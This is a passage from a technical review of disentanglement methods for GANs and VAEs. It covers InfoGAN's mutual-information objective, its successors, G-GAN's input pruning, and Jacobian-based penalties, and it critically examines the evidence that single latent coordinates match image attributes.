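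The information term does little to prevent such side effects. If strokes thicken as a digit leans, $Q$ can infer $c_2$ from thickness as well as slant, and the reward may even increase. The term does discourage the noise variables from changing the slant, because that would make $c_2$ harder to infer from it. InfoGAN therefore encourages consistency, where fixing the code fixes the attribute, more than restrictiveness, where changing the code changes only that attribute. Restrictiveness is difficult to judge from a grid, and Castro and colleagues later measured the digits instead.

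Chen and colleagues also trained an ordinary GAN with the same kind of code and a $Q$ network, but did not reward the generator for making the code readable from the image. $Q$ recovered little information about the code, and varying $c_1$ changed the images in ways that had no clear meaning. This is good evidence that the reward gave the ten-way code its meaning, though Chen and colleagues acknowledged that a different architecture might retain more information without it. The published grids include no such control for $c_2$ and $c_3$, so they don't show how much an ordinary GAN's continuous inputs would have rotated or widened the digits.

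### Why mutual information does not choose the axes

Section by section of the latent space, $Q$ can learn to read a code however the generator has encoded it, and this creates a problem for continuous codes. Take a trained InfoGAN and pass $c_2$ and $c_3$ through the function $f$ from Theorem 1, which mixes two uniform variables while leaving their joint distribution unchanged. The new generator is $G_f(z,c) = G(z, f(c))$, with $c_1$ left alone. It produces the same distribution of images, so the GAN objective is the same. Its mutual information is also the same:

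$$I(c;\, G(z,f(c))) = I(f(c);\, G(z,f(c))) = I(c;\, G(z,c)).$$

The first equality holds because $f$ is invertible, so knowing $f(c)$ is equivalent to knowing $c$. The second holds because $f(c)$ has the same distribution as $c$. Yet in the new generator, changing either $c_2$ or $c_3$ alone changes both the digit's rotation and its width.

Lin and colleagues make the stronger point that a fully entangled code can have infinite mutual information with the image. Mutual information has no ceiling like $\ln 10$ when the code is continuous, because it rises by another 2.30 each time the code can be read from the image ten times more precisely. Zhu, Xu and Tao (2021), in *Where and What?*, likewise observe that objectives based on informativeness and independence cannot detect a rotation of the latent axes.

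A more accurate estimate of mutual information would not help, because the remixing argument also applies to the exact quantity. For instance, *Mutual Information Maximizing Quantum Generative Adversarial Network and Its Applications in Finance* (Lee, Shin and colleagues, 2023) replaces InfoGAN's bound with a neural estimator of mutual information, in a GAN whose generator is a quantum circuit. The change was meant to prevent mode collapse, and the remixing argument still applies.

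The ten-way code $c_1$ is better protected, because the only invertible functions from ten categories to themselves are relabellings, which do no harm. Remixing $c_1$ by itself therefore cannot turn a code for digit identity into one that mixes identity with slant. The code could still become entangled with the continuous codes, for example if raising $c_2$ tilted some digits to the left and others to the right. This protection may be one reason why the digit code is InfoGAN's most convincing result on MNIST.

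### What the prior and the form of Q add

InfoGAN uses approximations to maximise mutual information, and these could favour some axes over others. The independent uniform priors do little to determine the axes, because they rule out a plain rotation but not the curved function $f$.

The form of $Q$ matters more directly. Chen and colleagues used a factored Gaussian, which gives each continuous code its own mean and standard deviation but no correlation between the errors. Suppose the image reveals the rotation code with a typical error of 0.1 and the width code with an independent error of 0.3. Near the centre of the square, $f$ is almost a 45-degree rotation. After remixing, each code has an error of about 0.22, and the two errors have a correlation of 0.8 in size. A factored $Q$ cannot express that correlation, so its bound falls by

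$$\ln\frac{(0.1^2 + 0.3^2)/2}{0.1 \times 0.3} \approx 0.51,$$

even though the mutual information is unchanged. Training would then favour the separate codes. If both errors were 0.1, the loss would be zero and the preference would disappear. The encoders of VAEs favour particular axes for the same reason and with the same exception.

This advantage depends on $Q$ learning its standard deviations, and the sources disagree about whether it does. In the appendix to the InfoGAN paper, $Q$ outputs a standard deviation for each code, but Lin and colleagues write that InfoGAN fixes the variance at 1 to stop the reward from growing without limit. With a fixed variance, maximising $\log Q$ means minimising the total squared error. In the example, this error is $0.01 + 0.09 = 0.10$ before remixing and $0.05 + 0.05 = 0.10$ afterwards, so the preference vanishes near the centre of the square. Two implementations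 of InfoGAN could therefore differ in whether they favour separate codes.

Lin and colleagues also tested a $Q$ that can express correlations. They trained a standard InfoGAN on dSprites for 288,000 batches, then replaced its factored Gaussian with one that had a full covariance matrix. The disentanglement score dropped to 0.2, the lowest possible value with five codes, and training stopped early because the covariance matrix had become degenerate. The replacement allowed correlations, but it also let the variances shrink, whereas the original had held them fixed. Either change could have caused the collapse, so the result doesn't establish that the factored form was keeping the codes separate. A fairer test would let both versions learn their variances and differ only in the correlations.

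### The best of five runs

Chen and colleagues also trained InfoGAN on rendered images of faces and chairs, to compare it with DC-IGN, an earlier method that needed supervision. The face grids show codes for left–right pose, elevation, lighting direction and face width. For each attribute, they chose from five random runs the result that most resembled DC-IGN's.

This makes success look more frequent than it was. If only 30 per cent of runs produced a clean pose code, at least one run in five would do so 83 per cent of the time, and even at a rate of 20 per cent, the figure would be 67 per cent. The grids show that InfoGAN can learn these codes without labels, which was new for several of them, but give little idea of how often it does. Chen and colleagues do not say how many runs they did for the MNIST grids.

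Most of the attributes also had separate settings. Pose, elevation and lighting each had their own learning rates, and $\lambda$ was 0.2 for pose and 0.1 for the other two. Only face width and lighting came from the same network. The experiment did not demonstrate a single generator with four clean codes, although a reader who sees the four grids side by side could easily imagine one.

The chair experiment is more revealing because the network had only one continuous code. That code came to control the chair's rotation when its $\lambda$ was 10 and the chair's width when its $\lambda$ was 0.05. The dataset was the same, and neither setting specified rotation or width. The attribute a code controls can therefore depend on the training settings, and a researcher has to look at the images to identify it.

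### Successors based on pairs of images

Some of InfoGAN's reputation for poor disentanglement came from unstable training. An earlier implementation had scored 0.59 on dSprites under the FactorVAE metric, where a perfect score is 1. Lin and colleagues kept its objective but added spectral normalisation, which limits how sharply the discriminator's output can change, and gave the two networks different learning rates. Their version averaged 0.82 over 50 runs. The metric holds one known attribute fixed, varies the others and checks whether the fixed attribute can be identified from the code that varies least.

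Their own method, InfoGAN-CR, adds a task that resembles reading a traversal grid. The generator makes two images that share the value of one randomly chosen code, with new values drawn for the other codes. Another network predicts from the two images which code they share, and training rewards the generator when the prediction is right. To make the task easier at first, each of the other codes had to differ by at least 1.9 between the images, out of a possible 2, for the first 120,000 batches on dSprites. After that, they could differ by any amount. InfoGAN-CR scored 0.88 on average, and its mutual information gap was 0.37, up from 0.22 for the retuned InfoGAN. On 3DTeapots, a dataset of rendered teapots, the FactorVAE score rose from 0.76 to 0.82, but three of the other six measures fell by 0.01 and a fourth fell by 0.04.

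*Learning Disentangled Representations with Latent Variation Predictability* (Zhu, Xu and Tao, 2020) reversed the task. In its model, VPGAN, the two images differ in one code and share all the others, and a network predicts which code changed. The paper also proposed a label-free score, which is how often a fresh network, trained on a small number of such pairs, correctly identifies the changed code in new pairs. On the CelebA dataset of celebrity photographs, an ordinary GAN scored 12.9 per cent, the better of two InfoGAN settings 34.5 and the simpler version of VPGAN 64.5. In the InfoGAN traversals, one code both turned the face and changed the smile, while VPGAN had a cleaner code for each.

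The score measures almost exactly what VPGAN is trained to do, so it favours the method. Image quality was also worse. The Fréchet inception distance (FID), which is lower for more realistic images, rose from 24.1 for InfoGAN to 32.8 for VPGAN. On images of chairs, VPGAN's advantage in the score was much smaller, 42.0 against 36.7. Lin and colleagues report that an earlier method, which used the same kind of pairs but not InfoGAN's information term, scored only 0.39 on dSprites, below ordinary InfoGAN. They attribute part of InfoGAN-CR's success to combining the two terms.

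In principle, the remixing argument applies to both tasks. If each image reveals all its codes exactly, a sufficiently powerful network can read the codes from the two images and compare them one by one. It will find the shared or altered code whether or not the generator has mixed rotation with width. The benefit must therefore come from the limits of real networks, which can probably detect a shared size more easily than a shared weighted sum of size and angle. This plausibly explains the higher scores, but it doesn't guarantee similar results on a new dataset. When Lin and colleagues built a version of dSprites in which the position of each shape varies in polar coordinates (distance and angle), neither their method nor others recovered those two attributes.

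### Successors that restrict the codes

Other methods limit which codes the generator can use or how it can use them. *IB-GAN* inserts a layer $r$ between the random input and the image and penalises the information that passes through it. The penalty is $\beta$ times the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the distribution of $r$ for a given input and a standard Gaussian. With $\beta = 0$, the objective reduces to InfoGAN's. Each coordinate of $r$ has its own mean and variance, as in a VAE's encoder, but the layer cannot represent correlations between coordinates, which a rotation would generally create. There is therefore a clearer reason for training to favour particular axes than in InfoGAN. The best results on dSprites came with $\beta$ between about 0.07 and 0.21, values found by a search that used the known attributes. The images were no worse than InfoGAN's, with an FID on CelebA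 of 7.4 against 9.3.

Hsu and colleagues allow each code only ten values, which the network learns separately for each code, and add a strong penalty on large weights. Two such codes form a grid of 100 points, and a 45-degree rotation would move most of them off the grid. A function that shuffles the 100 points could still entangle the codes. The weight penalty is meant to discourage such complicated solutions, on the conjecture that the simplest generator is close to the true one. Applied to a version of InfoGAN, the method raised modularity, the degree to which each code carries information about only one attribute, from 0.50 to 0.63 on average over four datasets. The gain was much larger for an ordinary autoencoder, from 0.40 to 0.76. Hsu and colleagues acknowledge that "we do not understand why our method performs as well as it does".

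Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2019), in *Disentangling GAN with One-Hot Sampling and Orthogonal Regularization*, found that InfoGAN fails to separate more than about six continuous codes. When they trained it with 16 on CelebA, most of the codes produced similar changes. They also describe a code that began to add glasses early in training but later lost the effect. Their explanation is that the noise competes with the codes, since it can produce the same attribute and usually has around a hundred variables, compared with about ten codes.

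OOGAN alternates between ordinary uniform codes and one-hot codes, in which one entry is 1 and all the others are 0. For the one-hot codes, $Q$ must predict which entry is 1. InfoGAN's error in recovering uniform codes fell about as far as OOGAN's, but its error on one-hot codes barely improved. Part of that gap may reflect unfamiliar inputs, since 16 uniform draws almost never land near a one-hot code. OOGAN also feeds the noise in at a later layer, where it has less influence on the overall shape. On a measure of how different the effects of two codes look, OOGAN scored 2.77, OOGAN without one-hot codes 2.44, and InfoGAN 2.39. The score rises with visible differences between codes, whether or not a person could name them.

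*Where and What?* bases its restrictions on what people find easy to interpret. Its generator confines each code's effect to a few rectangular areas of the image, and its training loss encourages each code to produce a simple change. To test the idea of simplicity, Zhu and colleagues took a generator with one code for wall colour and one for floor colour, rotated the two axes by various angles, and used an image-recognition network to measure the total visual change along them. The total was lowest when each axis controlled one colour. If people prefer simple changes, images can contain evidence about which axes people would prefer. Confining effects to areas is a less general assumption. Zhu and colleagues dropped it for dSprites, where every attribute belongs to the same small shape, because it lowered the score.

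The table gives average FactorVAE scores on dSprites.

| Method | What it adds to an ordinary GAN | Score | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary GAN | nothing | 0.40 | *IB-GAN* |
| InfoGAN | readable codes | 0.61 | *IB-GAN* |
| InfoGAN, retuned | readable codes and more stable training | 0.82 | Lin and colleagues |
| IB-GAN | readable input and a limit on information | 0.80 | *IB-GAN* |
| *Where and What?* | readable codes with simple effects | 0.84 | Zhu and colleagues |
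| InfoGAN-CR | readable codes and the shared-code task | 0.88 | Lin and colleagues |

Retuning InfoGAN raised its score by 0.21 over the figure in the *IB-GAN* paper, while the best new objective added a further 0.06. Comparing a tuned new method with an untuned InfoGAN can therefore greatly exaggerate the value of the new objective. The number of codes also helped the top result. Zhu and colleagues point out that InfoGAN-CR had exactly as many codes as dSprites has attributes, whereas models are usually given more codes than they need. Nobody knows the right number for MNIST or Fashion-MNIST, and neither dataset has the attribute labels that Lin and colleagues used to choose the settings behind their 0.88.

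## Traversals after cutting the input to about eight variables

The designer of an InfoGAN has to choose the number of codes before training, whereas Tan and colleagues let training determine it. Their method, G-GAN (generalized GAN), starts with 64 random inputs and removes most of them while the generator learns, leaving about eight on both MNIST and Fashion-MNIST. Tan and colleagues traversed two of the remaining inputs for each dataset, naming them thickness and inclination for MNIST, and fabric quantity and clothing style for Fashion-MNIST. The method doesn't reward readable codes, so clean matches would suggest that a smaller input is enough to tie coordinates to attributes, but the published traversals are too few to establish that.

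The paper is mainly about how the number of inputs affects a GAN's accuracy, and interpretability is a side issue. It appeared as a preprint in May 2024, and in June 2025 its record still listed a single version and no journal. *Adaptive Learning of the Latent Space of Wasserstein Generative Adversarial Networks* (Qiu, Gao and Wang, 2024) presents a separate method with a similar aim.

### How the penalty removes inputs

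A generator with too few inputs cannot reproduce all the variation in the data, while one with too many needs a larger network, which is harder to fit from limited data. Tan and colleagues therefore define the best number of inputs as the smallest from which a smooth generator can reproduce the distribution exactly. The generator must be smooth because a sufficiently jagged function can spread a single random number over a whole square. The best number depends on both the images and the generators allowed, and it is not a count of attributes. On MNIST, the remaining inputs must also determine which digit appears, since G-GAN has no ten-way code for the digit.

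To find the number, Tan and colleagues use the matrix $B$ that multiplies $z$ before it reaches the generator $g_\theta$. $B$ has 64 rows, one for each entry of $Bz$. If row $i$ contains only zeros, entry $i$ is zero for every image, and the generator has in effect lost that input. Training adjusts $B$ and the generator's weights $\theta$ together:

$$\min_{B,\theta}\,\max_{w}\;\; \mathbb{E}_x[f_w(x)] - \mathbb{E}_z[f_w(g_\theta(Bz))] + \lambda_1 \sum_i \|B_i\| + \lambda_2 P(\theta) + \lambda_3 Q(\theta)$$

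Here $f_w$ is the discriminator, and $\|B_i\|$ is the length of row $i$ (the square root of the sum of its squared entries). $P$ measures how far each hidden layer is from the identity, a layer that returns its input unchanged and so can be removed. $Q$ is the sum of the absolute values of the generator's weights.

Whole rows can shrink to zero because the penalty uses each row's length rather than its square. Cutting a row's length from 0.02 to 0.01 reduces the penalty exactly as much as cutting it from 1.00 to 0.99. With squared lengths, the first cut would reduce the penalty by 0.0003 and the second by 0.0199, so the penalty would do little to shrink rows that were already short. Gradient steps rarely land on exactly zero, so Tan and colleagues also clipped every row below a threshold length to zero. They set the threshold at the point where the model's performance dropped sharply after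 clipping.

Every 250 updates, Tan and colleagues multiplied all three penalty weights by 1.1 in the first half of training and by 0.9 in the second. Over 50,000 updates, this schedule raises each weight to nearly 14,000 times its starting value by the midpoint, then lowers it to about 0.37 times its starting value. The heavy penalties are meant to remove redundant parameters, and the later reduction is meant to let the remaining ones recover.

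### What remained on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST

The experiments used small, fully connected networks with three layers of 256 units. Tan and colleagues added their penalties to two existing GANs, WGAN-GP and SNGAN, which restrain the discriminator in different ways. They trained every version three times on each dataset, and the table gives means with standard deviations in brackets.

| Method | Inputs, MNIST | FID, MNIST | Inputs, Fashion-MNIST | FID, Fashion-MNIST |
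|---|---|---|---|---|
| WGAN-GP | 64 | 144.10 (51.36) | 64 | 113.50 (3.51) |
| G-GAN, based on WGAN-GP | 7.7 (0.47) | 99.86 (3.94) | 7.7 (0.47) | 78.65 (2.01) |
| SNGAN | 64 | 239.26 (51.14) | 64 | 340.00 (12.77) |
| G-GAN, based on SNGAN | 7.7 (0.47) | 105.70 (1.45) | 7.7 (2.36) | 125.19 (2.93) |

On Fashion-MNIST, G-GAN's improvement over WGAN-GP is large compared with the variation between runs. On MNIST, WGAN-GP's results varied so much that three runs give only a rough estimate of its average, though G-GAN's clearly varied less. The comparison with SNGAN is less informative because the SNGAN baseline failed. Its printed sample of MNIST digits repeats much the same shape throughout.

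The number of inputs varies between runs, even though four of the averages are 7.7. A mean of 7.7 and a standard deviation of 0.47 fit runs that kept 7, 8 and 8 inputs, but for the SNGAN version on Fashion-MNIST, the only whole numbers that fit are 6, 6 and 11. A network with eleven inputs and one with six can hardly have divided the same variation among their coordinates in the same way, so at least some of the coordinates must depend on the random seed.

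The improvement in the images may have come mostly from removing layers rather than from reducing the input. Tan and colleagues tested the penalties separately in simulations with ten true variables. In one, a two-layer network generated the data, and WGAN-GP had an error of 4.20 on a measure of the distance between real and generated data. Penalising the rows of $B$ and the size of the weights cut the inputs from 50 to about 10, but the error was still high, at 4.86. Adding the depth penalty, which removes layers, reduced it to 0.25, so most of the improvement in this simulation came from removing layers.

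There is better evidence that the method finds roughly the right number of inputs on average. On a dataset of 53,500 CT scans, each described by 384 measurements, it kept about five inputs whether it started with 64 or 96. For MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, eight inputs agrees with earlier estimates of how many dimensions the images vary in. In the four simulations, the WGAN-GP version kept an average of between 9.8 and 12.1 inputs, close to the true ten. But the standard deviation over ten runs was between 4 and 6, so individual runs were often far from ten.

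### Two variables from each dataset

Tan and colleagues varied entries of $Bz$ from −2 to 2 and concluded that the inputs "might be interpretable" once compressed to the best number of variables. In the closing section, they wrote that the variables "seem to align" with visible features and called for more work on the structure of $B$ to ensure that they do. In the abstract, they state without hedging that the features align, but the more cautious wording fits the evidence better.

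The four grids show only a small selection of the inputs. Tan and colleagues had around 46 surviving inputs for each dataset, about eight per network from three runs of each of two versions of the method. Even if they looked at only one network, they printed grids for two of its seven or eight inputs. The other five or six might be just as clear, or might each change the digit, its slant and its width together.

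The names for the garment variables are also vague. "Fabric quantity" might mean longer sleeves, a wider body or a change from a top to a dress, and almost any change to a garment could count as a change of "clothing style". One could run a classifier on the images to check whether the garment's class changes along the row.

The paper also has no traversals of the uncompressed WGAN-GP to compare the grids with. That comparison matters because, with fewer inputs, a coordinate that seems to match an attribute is more likely to arise by chance. Suppose that moving one unit along some direction in a digit generator's latent space thickens the strokes by one pixel, and that training leaves the inputs at a random rotation. The input nearest to that direction would typically change thickness by about 0.32 pixels per unit if there were 64 inputs, and by about 0.64 if there were eight.

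Compression would thus double the best coordinate's effect on thickness without aligning coordinates with attributes. A one-unit step along that coordinate would still move about 0.77 units in directions that change things other than thickness. A viewer looking for thickness could easily overlook those changes, particularly in rough 28-by-28 images.

An ordinary WGAN-GP trained with eight inputs from the start would be a more useful comparison than one with 64. If its best two coordinates looked as clean as G-GAN's, the small number of inputs would explain the result, not the penalties. If G-GAN's looked cleaner over several seeds, the penalties would have contributed to interpretability too.

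### Whether the penalties can choose the axes

Ordinary GAN training leaves the rotation of Gaussian inputs undetermined. G-GAN's penalties could in principle settle it, so each needs checking.

Consider two inputs with $B = I$. The rows are $(1, 0)$ and $(0, 1)$, each of length 1, so the row penalty is 2. Rotating by 45 degrees gives the rows $(0.71, 0.71)$ and $(-0.71, 0.71)$. These also have length 1, and the penalty is still 2. The generator can undo the rotation $R$ in its first weight matrix $A_0$, because

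$$(A_0 R^{\top})(RB)z = A_0 B z.$$

The images and the row penalty are unchanged, yet an entry that controlled only thickness now controls a mixture of thickness and whatever the other entry controlled. The penalty determines how many rows remain, but here it doesn't affect which axes they lie along.

The result changes when the rows have unequal lengths. If the rows are $(1, 0)$ and $(0, 0.5)$, their lengths sum to 1.5. After the same rotation, both have length 0.79 and the total rises to 1.58. Among all rotations of a given $B$, the total is lowest when the rows are perpendicular, which makes the entries of $Bz$ uncorrelated. The row penalty can therefore favour uncorrelated inputs, but each of these may still mix several attributes.

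The depth penalty $P$ is no help. It covers only the layers after the first, and the rotation changes nothing but $B$ and $A_0$.

The weight penalty $Q$ includes $A_0$, and it can be lower for some axes than for others. Suppose two inputs each feed ten units of the first layer with weights of 1, and they share no units. The absolute weights add up to 20. After a 45-degree rotation, each input feeds all twenty units with weights of magnitude 0.71, and the total rises to 28.3. Training would then favour the original axes. If thickness and slant happened to use separate units, $Q$ would help to keep them on separate inputs.

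But $Q$ can also favour the wrong axes. Suppose both inputs feed the same ten units, one with weights of 1 throughout and the other with five weights of 1 and five of −1. The total is again 20. After the rotation, each input feeds only five units, with weights of 1.41, and the total falls to 14.1. If the original inputs were thickness and slant, the penalty would push training towards mixing them. Which axes $Q$ favours depends on how the hidden units represent the two attributes, and that need not match what people find natural to name.

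It is hard to tell how much $Q$ mattered on the image datasets. About a third of the generator's weights ended up at zero, compared with around 90 per cent in the simulations. Some of those zeros may come from a hidden layer reduced to the identity, which has zeros everywhere off its diagonal, so the weights from the remaining inputs could be quite dense. Tan and colleagues also used the Adam optimiser, which could itself favour some axes.

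Tan and colleagues prove that, under technical conditions and with enough data, the method selects the right number of inputs and its weights approach a set of best solutions. The theorem does not single out one of these solutions, and they note that even the smallest suitable network is not unique. The theory therefore does not settle whether single coordinates correspond to attributes people recognise.

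The simplest G-GAN simulation would allow a direct test. Each of its ten true variables affects a separate block of ten observed numbers, so a researcher could calculate the true variables from a generated example. They could then change one surviving entry of $Bz$ at a time and count how many true variables change. The main results give the number of inputs, the error and the share of zero weights, but not this count. The true variables are Gaussian, so matching the data alone would not favour the right axes, but the separate blocks suit the weight penalty well. If G-GAN failed to find the right axes here, there would be little reason to expect it to find them in pictures of clothes.

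### The scale and correlation of the inputs

The interval from −2 to 2 suits standard Gaussian inputs, but the entries of $Bz$ have mean zero and covariance $BB^{\top}$. The variance of entry $i$ is the squared length of row $i$ of $B$, and the covariance of two entries is the inner product of their rows.

Tan and colleagues drew the starting values in $B$ from the Gaussian $\mathcal{N}(0, 0.004)$. If 0.004 is the variance, a row of 64 values starts with a length of about 0.51, and an interval from −2 to 2 would reach nearly four standard deviations on either side. Training can change these lengths, and the row penalty favours shorter rows. Halving a row and doubling the matching weights in $A_0$ leaves every image unchanged. The same interval could therefore be modest for one input and extreme for another.

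Extreme values may change what a traversal seems to show. *Efficient Flow Matching using Latent Variables* (2025) includes MNIST traversals for two models that are not GANs, varying one coordinate at a time up to five standard deviations on either side of an image's own code. In one model, which builds images by a gradual flow from noise, most traversals changed the style of a 3 but left it recognisable as a 3, while at least two turned it into other digits of similar structure. If Tan and colleagues used a similarly wide interval for the clothing-style variable, a change of garment at the ends of a row could reflect the width of the interval more than the effect of ordinary variation in that input.

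A better range is easy to calculate. *Towards Evaluating Robustness of Prompt Adherence in Text to Image Models* (2025) describes VAEs in which some coordinates had standard deviations far below 1. For each coordinate, the traversals ran from 1.5 times its lowest value to 1.5 times its highest value in a batch of 128 images. G-GAN needs no sampling because the row lengths $\|B_i\|$ are the standard deviations. A traversal from $-2\|B_i\|$ to $2\|B_i\|$ would cover the usual 95 per cent of each input's values.

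Correlation between entries is harder to deal with. Suppose two entries each have variance 1 and their correlation is 0.8. In images where the second entry is −1, the first averages −0.8, with a standard deviation of 0.6. A traversal that raises the first to 2 while holding the second at −1 ends 4.7 of those standard deviations above that average. Each value is common by itself, but the generator would almost never have received the pair in training.

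One could let the second entry move with the first, as it does in ordinary samples, but that would traverse a direction rather than a single coordinate. One could also multiply the remaining entries by a square matrix that makes them uncorrelated. Many matrices would do this, and each gives different coordinates, so one would still have to choose which axes to use. Checking whether $BB^{\top}$ is close to diagonal would show whether the entries are correlated enough to cause this problem.

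### Single coordinates on Fashion-MNIST in other models

Other researchers have looked for single coordinates that correspond to recognisable attributes in non-GAN models of Fashion-MNIST. Their results suggest which attributes a single coordinate could capture in this dataset, but are weak evidence about whether training a GAN would produce such coordinates.

In *Enhancing Interpretability of Sparse Latent Representations with Class Information*, Sangari Abiz, Hosseini and Araabi (2025) report the most specific traversals. They used a sparse VAE, in which each image uses only some of the latent coordinates and the rest are zero. They added a penalty when two images with the same class label activated different coordinates. To make a traversal, they encoded a real image, changed one coordinate and decoded the result.

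In this model, coordinate 10 controls the length of upper-body garments and coordinate 19 the width or tightness of some clothes. For boots, sandals and sneakers, coordinate 28 changes how prominent the heel is, and coordinate 30 changes the thickness or height of the sole. These names are much more precise than "clothing style", but they come from looking at selected images, and the grids do not establish that nothing else changes.

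Sparsity gives this model preferred axes, which a Gaussian input lacks. If an image has the values $(2, 0)$ on two coordinates, a 45-degree rotation changes them to $(1.41, 1.41)$, making both active. The rotated values no longer fit a prior under which many coordinates are exactly zero. G-GAN, by contrast, switches each input off for every image or for none, so the remaining inputs are always active.

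Sparsity alone did not make the coordinates interpretable on Fashion-MNIST. When Sangari Abiz and colleagues trained the sparse VAE without the class penalty, coordinates 1 and 22 were active for every class, but traversals revealed no shared meaning in either. On MNIST, the same baseline had general coordinates for rotation and vertical contraction but none for thickness, although coordinate 5 may have controlled thickness in 4s and 9s. Adding the class penalty produced a coordinate that controlled thickness in all ten digits. The penalty uses class labels, a substantial extra source of information that G-GAN does not use.

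Li and Han (2022), in *Learning Sparse Latent Representations for Generator Model*, obtained sparse codes without labels, using a generator trained without an encoder or discriminator. They began with dense codes and gradually made the prior sparser, so that each coordinate could learn something before the prior pushed it towards zero. With 30 coordinates on Fashion-MNIST, each group of similar classes used its own small set of coordinates. When they imposed full sparsity from the start, some coordinates mixed structure from different categories. G-GAN's penalties rise for a similar reason.

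For Fashion-MNIST, Li and Han's evidence is a chart of which coordinates are active in each class. A coordinate active only for shoes could control the heel, the sole, the shade or a mixture of all three. Li and Han traverse single coordinates on photographs of faces, where they report changes such as adding glasses or a smile.

In *Generating Contrastive Explanations with Monotonic Attribute Functions*, Luss, Chen and colleagues (2020) explained an image classifier's decisions by what one would have to add to an image to change them, which required attributes people could name. Fashion-MNIST and a set of skin-lesion photographs have no attribute labels, so they used coordinates of a VAE trained to keep its coordinates uncorrelated. They kept only the coordinates they could interpret, which for lesions included size and roundness. This selection is reasonable for explaining a classifier,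 since a few good coordinates are enough, but it gives no estimate of how many were interpretable before the selection.

Sangari Abiz and colleagues argue that Fashion-MNIST has no attribute common to all ten classes, unlike MNIST, where every digit has a thickness and a slant. Shirts have no heels, for example, so a sparse model can reserve a coordinate for heels and leave it at zero for shirts. G-GAN cannot do this, so an input that changes heels will usually affect shirts too, and the input's name may have to cover different changes in different classes. "Fabric quantity" could be such a name, since longer sleeves on a pullover and a taller shaft on a boot both fill more of the frame.

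## Penalties that align image changes with coordinate axes

G-GAN's penalties act on weights and layers, so they only indirectly affect how a coordinate changes the image. Other methods compare the image changes that different coordinates produce and penalise the generator when those changes overlap or interfere. On synthetic shapes and scenes, these penalties have brought single coordinates much closer to recognisable attributes. But the condition they impose is geometric, and a generator can meet it with coordinates that don't correspond to any attribute people would recognise.

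### The Jacobian and the steps that change the image most

Column $i$ of the Jacobian $J$ lists how fast each pixel changes as coordinate $i$ rises, so a small step $v$ in the latent space changes the image by about $Jv$. Integrating column $i$ along a traversal of coordinate $i$ gives the difference between the last image and the first. *From Core to Detail* (2026) uses this difference to visualise the coordinates of flows, which are generators that can also map an image back to its latent vector.

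The size of the change follows from the matrix $M = J^{\top}J$:

$$\|Jv\|^2 = v^{\top}J^{\top}J\,v = v^{\top}Mv$$

$M$ has one row and one column per coordinate. The diagonal entry $M_{ii}$ is the squared size of the image change that coordinate $i$ produces. The entry $M_{ij}$ is the inner product of the changes from coordinates $i$ and $j$, computed by multiplying them pixel by pixel and summing. If it is zero, the two changes are orthogonal. The leading eigenvector of $M$ is the step of length 1 that changes the image most, and the next eigenvector changes it most among the length-1 steps perpendicular to the first. Any two of these eigenvectors also produce orthogonal image changes.

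Take an image with only two pixels. Raising $z_1$ by one unit brightens the left pixel by 2 and the right pixel by 1, and raising $z_2$ does the reverse:

$$J = \begin{pmatrix} 2 & 1 \\ 1 & 2 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad M = \begin{pmatrix} 5 & 4 \\ 4 & 5 \end{pmatrix}$$

The leading eigenvector is the diagonal $(0.71, 0.71)$, with eigenvalue 9. A unit step along it brightens each pixel by 2.12, a change of size 3. The other eigenvector is $(0.71, -0.71)$, with eigenvalue 1. A unit step along it brightens the left pixel by 0.71 and darkens the right by 0.71, a change of size 1. Changing either coordinate alone produces a mix of these two effects.

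Aligning the eigenvectors with the axes means changing the generator so that $z_1$ alone brightens both pixels and $z_2$ alone shifts brightness from one to the other. $M$ then has 9 and 1 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. Rotating the latent vector by 45 degrees is enough in this example, but in a real generator $J$ varies with the latent vector. One rotation therefore cannot align the eigenvectors everywhere, and researchers have to train the generator itself.

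### Curved paths in entangled GANs

Ramesh, Choi and LeCun (2019), in *A Spectral Regularizer for Unsupervised Disentanglement*, first examined the eigenvectors in GANs trained without any such penalty. From a starting latent vector, they computed the eigenvector of a chosen rank and took a small step along it. They repeated this from each new point hundreds of times, which traced a curved path through the latent space.

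In a GAN with 256 coordinates trained on bedroom photographs, the leading path smoothly changed the camera angle while preserving the contents of the room. In a GAN with only three coordinates trained on dSprites, the leading path shrank a square, turned it into a heart, enlarged the heart and began to rotate it. Each stretch of this path changed only one or two attributes, but the whole path changed several. On CelebA faces, the leading path changed the direction of the head from one starting point, and gender, hair length or hair colour from three others. So an entangled GAN can change attributes separately in each small region of its latent space, even if no coordinate or other straight direction keeps the same meaning throughout.

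### Turning the eigenvectors towards the axes

The penalty that Ramesh and colleagues designed straightens these paths and lays them along the axes. For the leading eigenvector $v$, which has length 1, the penalty is

$$R_1 = \sum_{i \neq 1} v_i^2 - v_1^2 = 1 - 2v_1^2.$$

This term is 0 for the diagonal eigenvector in the two-pixel example and reaches its minimum, −1, when $v$ lies along the first axis. Training adds a similar term for each of the next eigenvectors, with the largest weight on the leading eigenvector's term. Without these weights, the eigenvectors did not line up with their intended axes.

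Computing the eigenvectors exactly at every training step would be slow, so the method estimates them by power iteration, which repeatedly multiplies a vector by $M$ and rescales it to length 1. In the two-pixel example, starting from $(1, 0)$ gives $(0.78, 0.62)$ after one step and $(0.72, 0.70)$ after two, which is close to the diagonal.

On dSprites, Ramesh and colleagues tested how well a linear classifier could identify the attribute two images shared from the differences between their latent vectors. Their GAN scored 92.3 out of 100. Published scores were 73.5 for InfoGAN and 99.2 for a β-VAE, a VAE with a stronger penalty on the information in its latent vector. Principal component analysis (PCA), which only finds perpendicular directions of greatest variation in the pixels, scored 84.9. The comparison doesn't include a GAN with the same architecture but without the penalty, so it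 doesn't show how much alignment contributed. Ramesh and colleagues also stabilised training by adding noise to the discriminator's inputs, and acknowledged that this might have helped InfoGAN too.

### The Hessian Penalty

Peebles, Peebles and colleagues (2020), in *The Hessian Penalty*, began from a different requirement: the effect of moving one coordinate should not depend on the values of the others. For a single output number $x_p$ of the generator, the Hessian is the matrix of second derivatives, $H^{(p)}_{ij} = \partial^2 x_p/\partial z_i\,\partial z_j$. An off-diagonal entry is the rate at which the effect of coordinate $i$ changes as coordinate $j$ moves. The loss adds up the squares of these entries and takes the worst output:

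$$\mathcal{L}_H = \max_p \sum_i \sum_{j \neq i} \big(H^{(p)}_{ij}\big)^2$$

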